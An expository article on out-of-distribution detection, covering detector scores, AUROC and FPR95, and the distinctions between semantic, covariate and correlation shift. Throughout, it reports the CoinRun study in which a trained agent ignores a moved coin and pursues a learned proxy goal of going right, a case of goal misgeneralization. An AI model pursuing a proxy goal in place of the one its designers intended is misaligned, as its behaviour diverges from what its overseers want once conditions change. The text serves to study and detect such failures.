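# Out-of-distribution detection and the novelty that matters to a goal: semantic shift, covariate shift and broken correlations

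## What an out-of-distribution detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs to a running machine-learning system that do not come from the distribution that produced its training data. Inputs that do come from it are called in-distribution. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will still label an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", sometimes with great confidence, and a detector is meant to flag the aeroplane before anyone acts on the label. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The older terms anomaly, novelty and outlier detection overlap with it in meaning, and many authors use them interchangeably.

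Agents that act need such warnings as much as classifiers do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by trial and error to play CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to a random reachable spot, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, jumping and dodging as skilfully as before. It had apparently learned to go right, a proxy goal that coincided with the intended goal only while the coin stayed at the end. The researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue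 a proxy goal. An onlooker would have seen nothing wrong until the agent ran past the coin. Whether an automatic alarm could have given an earlier warning depends on what it computes.

### From a score to a response

For each input, a detector computes one number, the score $s(x)$. Suppose that a higher score means a stranger input. (Many papers use the opposite sign, so that a high score means "familiar"; the detector behaves the same either way.) An engineer chooses a threshold $\delta$, and the detector flags the input $x$ whenever

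$$s(x) > \delta.$$

Choosing $\delta$ means deciding how many ordinary inputs one is willing to flag, and it requires no novel inputs. The engineer sets aside part of the training data, scores these held-out examples, and places $\delta$ so that a chosen share of them, commonly 95%, falls below it. A network tends to be more confident about the examples it learned from, so a threshold based on those would be too strict and flag ordinary inputs too often. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure for a robot monitor, fitting it to 80% of the data from 300 successful runs and setting its threshold on the remaining 20%.

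Some detectors have settings besides the threshold, and tuning those may require examples of novelty. ODIN, the detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, rescales a classifier's outputs and slightly alters each image before scoring it. Its designers chose the amount of rescaling and alteration using 1,000 held-out images from each novel dataset. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, objected that such images are usually unavailable in advance, but Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of novel images hardly mattered.

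On a robot or in a game, inputs arrive as a stream, and the score can use everything received so far. Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor uses the robot controller's internal activity to estimate how much of the task remains, then subtracts the amount that would remain at that moment in an average successful run. It raises an alarm the first time this lag exceeds $\delta$. Timing therefore matters as well as accuracy. In CoinRun, for example, an alarm is most useful while the coin is still ahead of the agent.

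A flag is useful only if something responds to it. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, suggest that a drone in unfamiliar surroundings could fly very cautiously or stop operating, and that data from the new surroundings could be used for retraining. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) mentions handing control to a human operator. The system may also log the input for someone to label later. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that a robot must always take some action, whether or not an input is flagged, and that the fallback can itself be dangerous. For example, a drone that lands because its vision has become unreliable could land on a busy road.

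In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent in the coin game ask for help. They ran the agent on levels like those used in training and recorded the probability it gave its most probable action at each time step. They set the threshold at a low percentile of these values, such as the 20th. On levels where the coin had been moved, a second agent with experience of moved coins chose the next action whenever the first agent's probability fell below the threshold. Because requests for help would take up a real supervisor's time, they also recorded the share of time steps at which the agent asked.

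### Where the score comes from

The cheapest source of a score is a classifier that already exists for some other purpose. Such a network ends by producing one number $z_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of these values, the maximum softmax probability, as a measure of familiarity. Written as a measure of strangeness, it is

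$$s(x) = 1 - \max_c\, p(c \mid x).$$

The score is one minus the highest class probability. If a classifier gives an image 0.97 for cat, 0.02 for dog and 0.01 for fox, the image scores 0.03. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it scores 0.60. The method needs no further training, and it can be applied to a game by replacing the classes with the agent's possible actions, as Trinh and colleagues did. It assumes that the network will be less confident on kinds of input absent from its training data, which networks often are not.

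Distance-based scores look one step further back in the network. Just before the final layer, the network has converted the image into a long list of numbers, its features $f(x)$, and images of the same class tend to lie close together when one treats these lists as points in space. Lee and colleagues take the mean position $\mu_c$ of each class over the training images, together with a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, common to all classes, which records how widely and in which directions the features scatter around their means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

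$$s(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

Unlike ordinary distance, this score uses $\Sigma^{-1}$ to measure each departure from the class mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose a network has just two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A departure of 5 units adds $(5/10)^2 = 0.25$ to the score along the first feature and $(5/1)^2 = 25$ along the second. Computing the means and the covariance takes one pass over the labelled training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the general objection that a classifier doesn't need to keep features that would separate its classes from inputs outside them.

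A density score does without the classifier. A generative model learns a density $p(x;\theta)$ over whole inputs: training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the training data become as likely as possible under the model. The score is then

$$s(x) = -\log p(x;\theta),$$

which is large where the model expects few inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite a 1994 paper by Bishop for the idea that a system should refuse to predict in such regions, because it has probably seen too few examples there to decide reliably. The model needs no labels, only inputs. Its output is a density and not the probability that $x$ is familiar, so a single value tells one little until one compares it with the values for held-out data. The idea sounds close to the definition of being out of distribution, though Nalisnick and colleagues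 found models that gave plainly foreign images a higher density than the images they had learned from.

### Counting the mistakes

The scores of these families run on unrelated scales, so a comparison between detectors has to rest on the mistakes they make. A false alarm is the flagging of an input that the detector should have accepted. A miss is the acceptance of an input that it should have flagged. Suppose that a detector gives the following scores to ten familiar and ten novel inputs:

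| Inputs | Scores, from least to most strange |
|---|---|
| Ten familiar | 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 24, 30, 35, 42, 70 |
| Ten novel | 28, 40, 55, 60, 66, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 |

With the threshold at 50, the detector raises one false alarm, for the familiar input that scored 70, and misses the novel inputs that scored 28 and 40. Lowering the threshold to 25 removes both misses but results in four false alarms. Raising it to 70 removes every false alarm, but the detector then misses five novel inputs.

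Researchers who want to compare scores without choosing a threshold use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. The ten novel and ten familiar inputs in the table form 100 pairs. The novel input at 28 scores higher than six familiar ones, and the input at 40 scores higher than eight. Those at 55, 60 and 66 each score higher than nine, and the top five score higher than all ten. The order is therefore right in 6 + 8 + 27 + 50 = 91 pairs, an AUROC of 91%. A detector that scores at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

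The other common figure, FPR95, is measured at a single threshold. In most image papers it is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. With only ten familiar inputs in this set, all ten must pass to reach 95%. That puts the threshold at 70, where the detector also accepts five of the ten novel inputs, so FPR95 is 50% even though AUROC is 91%. If the strangest familiar input had scored 45 instead of 70, AUROC would have risen only to 94%, while FPR95 would have dropped to 20%. No single image has that much influence in a test set of thousands, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the scores of the few strangest familiar inputs.

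Neither number gives the proportion of alarms that are genuine, which depends on how rare novel inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. With its threshold at 50, the toy detector flags 10% of familiar inputs and catches 80% of novel ones. If one input in a thousand is novel, it will raise about 125 false alarms for every novel input it catches, even though its AUROC is still 91%.

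The name FPR95 can also be confusing. It is short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and most image papers count in-distribution inputs as the positives. Liang and colleagues state this explicitly, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same. A "false positive" in these papers is a novel image that the detector took for a familiar one, which is a miss. Robotics papers often use the term the other way round. Farid and colleagues, for example, count a false positive when the detector declares an in-distribution environment OOD. With its threshold at 50, the toy detector has a false positive rate of 20% in the image papers' sense and 10% in the robotics papers' sense. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, it stays the same when the positive and negative labels are swapped and the sign of the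 score is reversed.

Even specialist papers sometimes describe FPR95 inconsistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, correctly defines it as the proportion of OOD inputs that pass for in-distribution, but then says it measures a model's tendency to "false alarms". *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, calls OOD inputs the positive class but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified. Taken literally, this would give every detector a rate of 5%, so the figure is presumably the usual one, the share of OOD inputs accepted as in-distribution. With any paper, it is safest to check which inputs the percentage counts and how the detector classified them.

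The evaluations of some robot monitors differ even more from those in the image papers, because they score an alarm by whether the robot succeeds at its task. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a false positive as an alarm during a successful run, and *ReAP* (2026), another failure monitor, also counts its false alarms on successful runs. If a household robot raises an alarm in a kitchen unlike any it has seen and then washes the dishes without trouble, the alarm counts as a mistake under this scoring, though it would count as correct in a test that sorts inputs into familiar and novel.

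## Covariate shift and semantic shift

The household robot in its unfamiliar kitchen has met a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. Researchers contrast this with semantic shift, in which the correct answer is something the system never learned to give. For a classifier trained on daylight photographs to answer "dog" or "vehicle", night-time photographs of dogs and vehicles are a covariate shift, because one of the two answers is still right for each picture. Photographs of chairs are a semantic shift, because neither answer is right.

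Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the standard formulas. Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its correct label, and let $P_{tr}$ and $P_{te}$ be the distributions in training and in use. Covariate shift means that

$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x).$$

The first condition holds when some images become more or less common, as night scenes would here. The second holds when each image keeps its correct label. For semantic shift, let $Y_{tr}$ be the set of labels in the training data and $Y_{te}$ the set in the new data. Then

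$$Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \varnothing, \quad \text{so that} \quad P_{tr}(y) = 0 \ \text{ for every } y \in Y_{te}.$$

The two sets of labels do not overlap. If a stream contains pictures of both chairs and dogs, the definition applies to the chair pictures but not to the stream as a whole.

Photographs of chairs also change $P(x)$, so the two definitions are not opposites. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, describe semantic shift as a change in both the images and the classes, and covariate shift as a change in the images alone. The distinction therefore depends on the label, and the condition on $P(y \mid x)$ is hard to check. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe covariate-shifted data as including inputs from regions that the training data do not cover. If the training set had no pencil sketches,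 it provides no value of $P_{tr}(y \mid x)$ for a sketch, so someone has to decide that a sketch of a dog counts as a dog.

### Two axes, or two bands of detail

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treat semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. They describe an image by its attributes, such as colour, texture or the shape of a bird's beak. The semantic attributes $Y_S$ determine the image's category, and the covariate attributes $Y_C$ can vary without changing it. A semantic shift occurs when $p_{test}(Y_S) \neq p_{train}(Y_S)$, and a covariate shift when $p_{test}(Y_C) \neq p_{train}(Y_C)$. In their example, a self-driving car's vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift, so a bicycle at night would be both.

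Wang and colleagues justify this division by how classifiers learn. Training makes a network sensitive to $Y_S$ and insensitive to $Y_C$, so changes in each should affect it differently. However, their definition of semantic shift is broader than the standard one. If vehicles become twice as common, $p(Y_S)$ changes even though no new class has appeared. And because each formula covers only one group of attributes, neither captures a change that is only in which categories appear in which surroundings.

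The same paper also gives another formula for semantic shift, in which $P(y \mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ does not. Taken literally, this means that the photographs stay the same but their correct labels change. The first bicycle wouldn't count as semantic shift under this formula, because it changes $P(x)$. Wang and colleagues say that no framing of distribution shift is uniquely optimal.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, define the shifts without using labels. They pass each image through a filter $l$, in practice a slight Gaussian blur, which keeps broad shapes and shading: $x_L = l(x)$. Subtracting the result from the original leaves the fine detail, $x_H = x - x_L$, which includes sharp edges and sensor noise. The definitions are then

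| | Broad shapes, $P(x_L)$ | Fine detail given the shapes, $P(x_H \mid x_L)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic shift | changes | stays about the same |
| Covariate shift | stays about the same | changes |

Viviers and colleagues are interested in faults of imaging equipment. They distinguish a change of domain, such as from photographs to sketches, from a change in sensory conditions, such as lighting, camera or image quality, and concentrate on the latter. Their definition needs no labels, which is useful for that purpose. But it equates meaning with coarse shape, and two species of mushroom may differ only in fine detail. Dusk changes the broad shading of a street but not the objects in it, so under this definition nightfall would be at least partly a semantic shift, although they list lighting among the covariate shifts.

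### New classes or wrong answers

Much of the disagreement arises because people want different things from a detector. Yang and colleagues distinguish new-class detection from failure detection. New-class detection is meant to find unknown kinds of object, for instance so that engineers can collect examples and extend the classifier. For this purpose, an image is in-distribution if its class was among the training classes, regardless of which model is running. In failure detection, the detector should flag the images that a particular model gets wrong.

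Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for the second aim, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. They warn that very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. Averly and Chao turn the same idea into a definition of OOD. For a classifier $f$, each image gets the mark

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(x) = y, \\ -1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq y, \end{cases}$$

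and the detector should accept the images marked $+1$ and flag those marked $-1$. A new class always gets $-1$, because the classifier can answer only with labels it has learned. So does an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set often contains such images, since classifiers are rarely perfect.

A third policy is to flag every change, whether in class or in style. According to Yang and colleagues, Generalized ODIN, a later variant of the ODIN detector, brought covariate shift into OOD detection in this way, and later researchers objected that a model ought to cope with a new style instead of rejecting it. For the dog-or-vehicle classifier, the three policies give these instructions:

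| Input | Flag new classes | Flag new classes and styles | Flag wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, answer "dog" | accept | accept | accept |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, answer "vehicle" | accept | accept | flag |
| Sketch of a dog, answer "dog" | accept | flag | accept |
| Sketch of a dog, answer "vehicle" | accept | flag | flag |
| Photograph of a chair, either answer | flag | flag | flag |

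Averly and Chao treat the first two policies as special cases of the third. It is right to accept every sketch if the classifier never errs on a known class in any style, and to flag every sketch if the classifier is always correct on ordinary photographs and always wrong on sketches.

Real classifiers fall at different points between these extremes. Averly and Chao compared two ResNet-50-type networks on variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was trained on ImageNet in the usual way, and the other came from CLIP, a model trained on much more diverse images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the first network classified 36.2% of images correctly and the second 60.6%. At least 24% of these images should therefore raise an alarm with the first network but not with the second. On ImageNetV2, a newer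 set of ordinary photographs, the first network did better, classifying 72.4% correctly compared with 59.5% for the second.

The aim also affects where to set the threshold. The usual rule is to accept 95% of in-distribution images, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao instead accept 95% of the ones it gets right. Detectors tend to score misclassified images as less familiar, so leaving them out allows a stricter threshold. With the standard network, every detector they tried then accepted fewer images of new classes, and the maximum softmax probability improved most. The stricter threshold also rejects more in-distribution images, but mostly ones that the classifier would have got wrong.

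Viviers and colleagues object that this view gives every model its own rejection criteria, even on the same dataset, and that it requires a good classifier to begin with. The objection is sound for someone checking a scanner for faults, who needs an answer that doesn't depend on the classifier. It has less force for someone deciding whether to trust a classifier's label, because that decision concerns one particular model. Under either use, nobody can compute $z$ while the system is running, because that requires the correct label, so the detector has to predict $z$ from the image and the network's response.

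*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also defines OOD relative to the model, but does so through the joint distribution of the input and the model's output. It argues that a definition based only on inputs describes outlier detection, which is a separate problem.

Researchers disagree about what counts as OOD. Some include only new classes, while others also include changes in style, context or domain, as the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reserves the term for semantic shift and treats failure detection as a different task, on which OOD detection methods generally do less well. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft landing by camera, has a separate category for out-of-model-scope monitoring, which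 looks for inputs outside a model's reliable operating region, even if they are close to the training data. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) assesses the detection of misclassifications and outliers together. A claim that a detector "works" can therefore mean that it finds new classes or that it finds mistakes, and Yang and colleagues' experiments with ImageNet-OOD show that the best detector for one need not be the best for the other.

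### Cats, mushrooms and blurred dogs

Suppose the dog-or-vehicle classifier is given an image of a cat. "Cat" is not among its labels, so by the standard definition this is a semantic shift. But Yang and colleagues, who use this example, point out that a network can separate dogs from vehicles by learning to separate animals from vehicles. If the labels are "animal" and "vehicle", the cat is an unusual member of a known class. They call this a semantically-grounded covariate shift. Which description applies depends on whether the network learned to recognize dogs or animals, not on the cat, and the training data fit both equally well because every animal in it was a dog.

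Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving such cases out of their own test set of new classes. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Before choosing new classes, they redefined each of the 1,000 known classes as the broadest WordNet category it could stand for while remaining distinct from the others. This makes the test cleaner, but it doesn't help an engineer whose classifier is given one of the excluded cases, such as a picture of a cat.

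New subclasses cause problems even when the network has learned exactly the intended categories. If every dog in the training set was a spaniel, a mastiff is a covariate shift under the label "dog" and a semantic shift under labels for breeds. Test sets have confused the two kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues found that ImageNet-O, a collection of supposedly new classes, included "pastry dough", although ImageNet already has a class called "dough". Species, another such collection, included the mushroom *Agaricus xanthodermus*, although ImageNet has a class for agarics. A detector that accepts a picture of pastry dough will be scored as missing a novelty, even if the classifier correctly labels the picture "dough".

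Some labels have different meanings but are nearly impossible to tell apart in a photograph. Violins and violas differ visibly in size only when they are side by side. Almost every picture labeled "aqualung" in ImageNet's wider collection shows a diver wearing one, so the known class "scuba diver" fits it too. The hierarchy did not settle these cases, so Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing 637 usable classes by hand.

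In ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, blur counts as covariate shift and each image keeps its original label. This is reasonable for mild blur, but enough blur may turn a dog and a small car into the same grey patch. The label then records which photograph the patch was made from and no longer describes anything visible in it. Viviers and colleagues' definitions don't cover this case neatly either. A blur much stronger than their filter removes fine detail but also alters the broad shapes, so the image changes in both columns of their table and fits neither row. The model-specific view does give an answer, which is to flag the patch if the classifier gets it wrong, but this also means accepting a blurred dog if the classifier happens to guess "dog".

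In most of these cases, the same image can count as a semantic or a covariate shift, depending on the labels. Averly and Chao make the general point that if the label includes both style and class, a covariate shift becomes a semantic one. For a classifier with the labels "photograph of a dog" and "photograph of a vehicle", every sketch would belong to a new class. A shift is therefore semantic only relative to a set of labels. Wang and colleagues partly accept this when they say that small datasets without an explicit taxonomy, such as CIFAR, are poorly suited to defining semantic shift. A taxonomy makes the choice of labels explicit, but different labels could still have been chosen.

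A change in anything the labels don't record is a covariate shift, however much it matters. The labels "dog" and "vehicle", for example, don't record whether a vehicle is moving. If every vehicle in the training photographs was parked, a vehicle driving towards the camera is a covariate shift, and so is one in an unfamiliar shade of green, though only the first would matter to a pedestrian. A change in the position of a coin in a game is also a covariate shift if no label records the position.

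### Harmless and harmful changes

Researchers usually sort shifts to decide what to do about them. Jaziri and colleagues note that some inputs are corrupted and best discarded, while others are a reason to adapt or retrain the model. They add that the right response can differ even between two covariate shifts.

A detector's score is a poor guide to the type of shift. Jaziri and colleagues scored several kinds of unfamiliar image with detectors based on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but scores for the different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. Neither a clustering algorithm nor a small network trained for the purpose could identify the kind nearly as well as the detectors could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The scores still carried some information about the kind, since flipped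 CIFAR pictures scored closer to the familiar ones than butterflies or handwritten digits did.

They also prove that part of the problem is unavoidable with a single score. Many different images normally share the same score, so one can make some of them more common and others rarer without changing how often each score occurs. Doing this in two different ways produces two distinct shifts that no test based on that score can tell apart. The proof shows only that such pairs exist; the overlapping scores are better evidence that they are common in practice.

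Covariate shift can be harmful and semantic shift can be harmless, so the type of shift alone doesn't determine whether a system should carry on or the detector should raise an alarm. Yang and colleagues gloss the two terms as "label-preserving" and "label-altering", which makes it easy to assume that the first kind can always be ignored and the second always needs an alarm.

In Averly and Chao's comparison, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 72.4% of the newer photographs in ImageNetV2 but only 24.1% of ImageNet's sketches. Both are covariate shifts by the usual definition, because the images show objects from classes that the network knew. Classifying a shift as covariate therefore doesn't establish whether the network will still get most images right.

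Suppose the dog-or-vehicle classifier controls a gate that should open for vehicles and stay shut for animals. A cat walks up and the classifier labels it "dog", so the gate stays shut. That is the right action, even though the class is new and the label is wrong. Under Averly and Chao's definition, a detector should still flag the cat, although stopping the gate to ask for help would not benefit the gate's owner.

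## A broken correlation between proxy and goal

The gate still does the right thing when it encounters an unknown animal, whereas the CoinRun agent fails when the coin is moved, even though every object in the level is familiar. In training, the coin always stood beside the end wall, so the position of either one reliably predicted the position of the other. Moving the coin is a correlation break, meaning that two features that occurred together in training no longer do, although neither is new by itself.

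### Two rewards that agree in training

Let $u$ be the square that the agent reaches with a move, $c$ the coin's square and $w$ the square next to the end wall. The intended reward $R$ and the proxy reward $R'$ for that move are

$$R = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } u = c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad R' = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } u = w, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In every training level $c = w$, so $R = R'$ for any move the agent could make, and an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads for the wall. More levels from the same generator don't help, because the coin is at the end in all of them. Langosco and colleagues normally used 100,000 levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), who introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on about two million.

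Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training selects a function by its score on the training data. If two functions both score well there but behave differently elsewhere, which one training produces depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to favor certain kinds of solution. Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce a proxy more readily if it yields reward more often than the intended goal or relies on simpler features. "Go right", for example, doesn't require the agent to recognize a coin.

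The wall is only one of several possible proxies. Langosco and colleagues trained an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the remaining reward. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although in a typical run the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Treating the actor's proxy as reaching $w$ is therefore a simplification, but it works for ordinary levels, where the agent can go no further right than the wall.

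### Covariate shift, or a change in what the wall predicts

Moving the coin is a covariate shift under the textbook definition if we take the three positions $(u, c, w)$ as the input and the reward as the correct answer. The distribution of inputs changes, because states with $c \neq w$ had probability zero in training and now occur often. The reward for any given state stays the same, since touching the coin still earns 10 and touching anything else still earns nothing. The game's program determines the correct answer outside the training data, whereas somebody had to decide it for the pencil sketches.

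The agent fails without any semantic shift. No new class appears whether the label is the reward, which is still either 0 or 10, or the best action, which is still one of the same 15 button combinations. *Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation for the set of games that includes CoinRun, lists these combinations as the available actions.

Now suppose that an observer records where the agent and the wall are, but not the coin. For this observer, the probability of a reward is

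$$P(r = 10 \mid u, w) = \sum_c P(r = 10 \mid u, c, w)\, P(c \mid u, w) = P(c = u \mid u, w).$$

The factor $P(r = 10 \mid u, c, w)$ is the rule of the game and stays fixed. The factor $P(c \mid u, w)$ describes where the coin tends to be, so it changes when the coin moves. In training, an agent that reached the wall always got the reward, so $P(r = 10 \mid u = w) = 1$. Suppose the coin is now equally likely to be on any of 20 squares, including the one by the wall, and the agent jumps over it on the other 19. Then $P(r = 10 \mid u = w) = 1/20$.

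For this observer, the input has stayed the same but the answer has changed, which the definition of covariate shift rules out. Whether the change counts as covariate shift therefore depends on which variables one conditions on. The rules of the game haven't changed, so "covariate shift" describes the game correctly. For an agent whose behaviour depends on the wall and hardly at all on the coin, a change in $P(r \mid u, w)$ better describes what has gone wrong.

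The agent receives an image that may show the coin, the wall, both or neither. Cobbe and colleagues give it a frame of 64 by 64 pixels with the agent in the middle, so much of the level is out of sight. Suppose the agent has run past a moved coin and can now see neither the coin nor the wall. The frame could be identical to one from training, even though the best move then was to the right and now it is to the left. Langosco and colleagues' network had no memory and received one frame at a time, so it could not tell these situations apart. A network with memory could in principle use the earlier frames that showed the coin.

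### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Research on making classifiers robust uses the terms diversity shift and correlation shift to distinguish a new background from a moved coin. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) observes that only some features of an image determine its label. An aeroplane is an aeroplane whatever its colour, and whether it is parked or flying. Diversity shift arises when the other features occur in only the training environment or only the test environment. Correlation shift arises when they occur in both but have a different relationship with the label in each.

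Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, is an example of correlation shift. Colour and label are strongly correlated in the training set, but the correlation is reversed in the test set. A classifier that relies on colour will do badly, even though it saw many red and green digits in training.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities in training and in the test, and let $z$ be a value of some feature that doesn't determine the label. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that occur in only one environment, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. For a feature with separate values, such as colour, Ye and colleagues' measures of diversity shift and correlation shift become

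$$D_{div} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|,$$

$$D_{cor} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\, q(z)} \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|.$$

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are very rare in either environment.

For the coin game, let the label be whether the agent is touching the coin, and let the feature be whether it is next to the end wall. Ye and colleagues assume that each label is equally common in both environments, so take 100 screenshots from each, with the agent touching the coin in 50:

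| | Training: touching the coin | Test: touching the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 screenshots next to the wall | 50 | 5 |
| 50 screenshots elsewhere | 0 | 45 |

Both values of the feature occur in both environments, so $D_{div} = 0$. At the wall, the probability of touching the coin falls from 1 to 0.1, and elsewhere it rises from 0 to 0.9. In each row, the probabilities of the two labels both change by 0.9, which gives

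$$D_{cor} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times 1.8\,] = 0.9.$$

If the experimenters instead keep the coin in place and give every test level a background that never occurred in training, the background feature has $D_{div} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) = 1$ and $D_{cor} = 0$.

By this measure the moved coin is almost pure correlation shift, but the result depends on the choice of features. If "a wall with no coin beside it" is a single feature, it occurs in the test but never in training, so it belongs in $\mathcal{S}$ and counts towards diversity shift. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which environment an image comes from, given its label, and compute both measures from the features it learns. Those features might well include a wall with no coin beside it.

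Diversity shift and correlation shift don't match the older terms exactly. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, and correlation shift as a "latent shift", because an unobserved variable can be correlated with both the features and the labels. In CoinRun, the unobserved variable would be the level generator's rule for placing the coin. But moving the coin also meets the textbook definition of covariate shift when the input includes the coin's position, so a claim about how a system handles covariate shift may not apply to this case.

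Correlation shift also occurs outside artificial examples. Ye and colleagues found a substantial amount between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, although a person can hardly tell the two collections apart. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow, so it would mislabel a husky in the snow even though it had seen both huskies and snow in training.

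An algorithm that helps with one kind of shift may do little for the other. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 algorithms intended to make classifiers more robust, and most of them beat ordinary training on no more than one kind. On the four datasets dominated by diversity shift, the best algorithm averaged 71.1% accuracy and ordinary training averaged 70.5%.

### How much of the image changes

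Suppose the coin covers 4 by 4 pixels in a frame of 64 by 64. Moving it within the frame uncovers 16 pixels and covers 16 others, so at most 32 of the frame's 4,096 pixels change, or 0.8%. Even if the coin measured 8 by 8 pixels, at most 128 would change, or 3.1%. A new background can change every pixel that isn't part of a platform, an obstacle or a character, which is most of the frame in an open stretch of a level.

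A new background can change the frame more than moving the coin does, even if its colours differ only slightly from the old one's. Each pixel has three colour values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Moving the smaller coin alters at most $32 \times 3 = 96$ values by at most 1 each, so the squared distance between the old and new frames is at most 96. A background that alters 3,000 pixels by 0.2 in each colour value produces a squared distance of $9{,}000 \times 0.2^2 = 360$. Ordinary play also changes the frame a lot, because the view follows the agent and a few steps shift the whole scene.

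These figures apply to raw pixels. A detector that uses a network's features or action probabilities could respond quite differently, and only tests on real detectors can show whether it does.

Many test frames contain no trace of the change at all, because the coin and the wall are both out of view. Ye and colleagues prove a result that puts a limit on what anyone can do with single frames. Given equal numbers of images from training and test, a network that guesses where each image came from can be right at most this often:

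$$\frac{1}{2} \int \max\{p(x), q(x)\}\, dx.$$

If 10% of test frames show something that never occurred in training, such as a coin with no wall beside it, and the other 90% are distributed exactly as in training, the limit is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.1) = 55\%$, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. This limit is for a network that has learned from examples of both environments, whereas an ordinary detector has only the training data. Detectors have a better chance over a whole episode, where one revealing frame may be enough if it comes before the agent has passed the coin.

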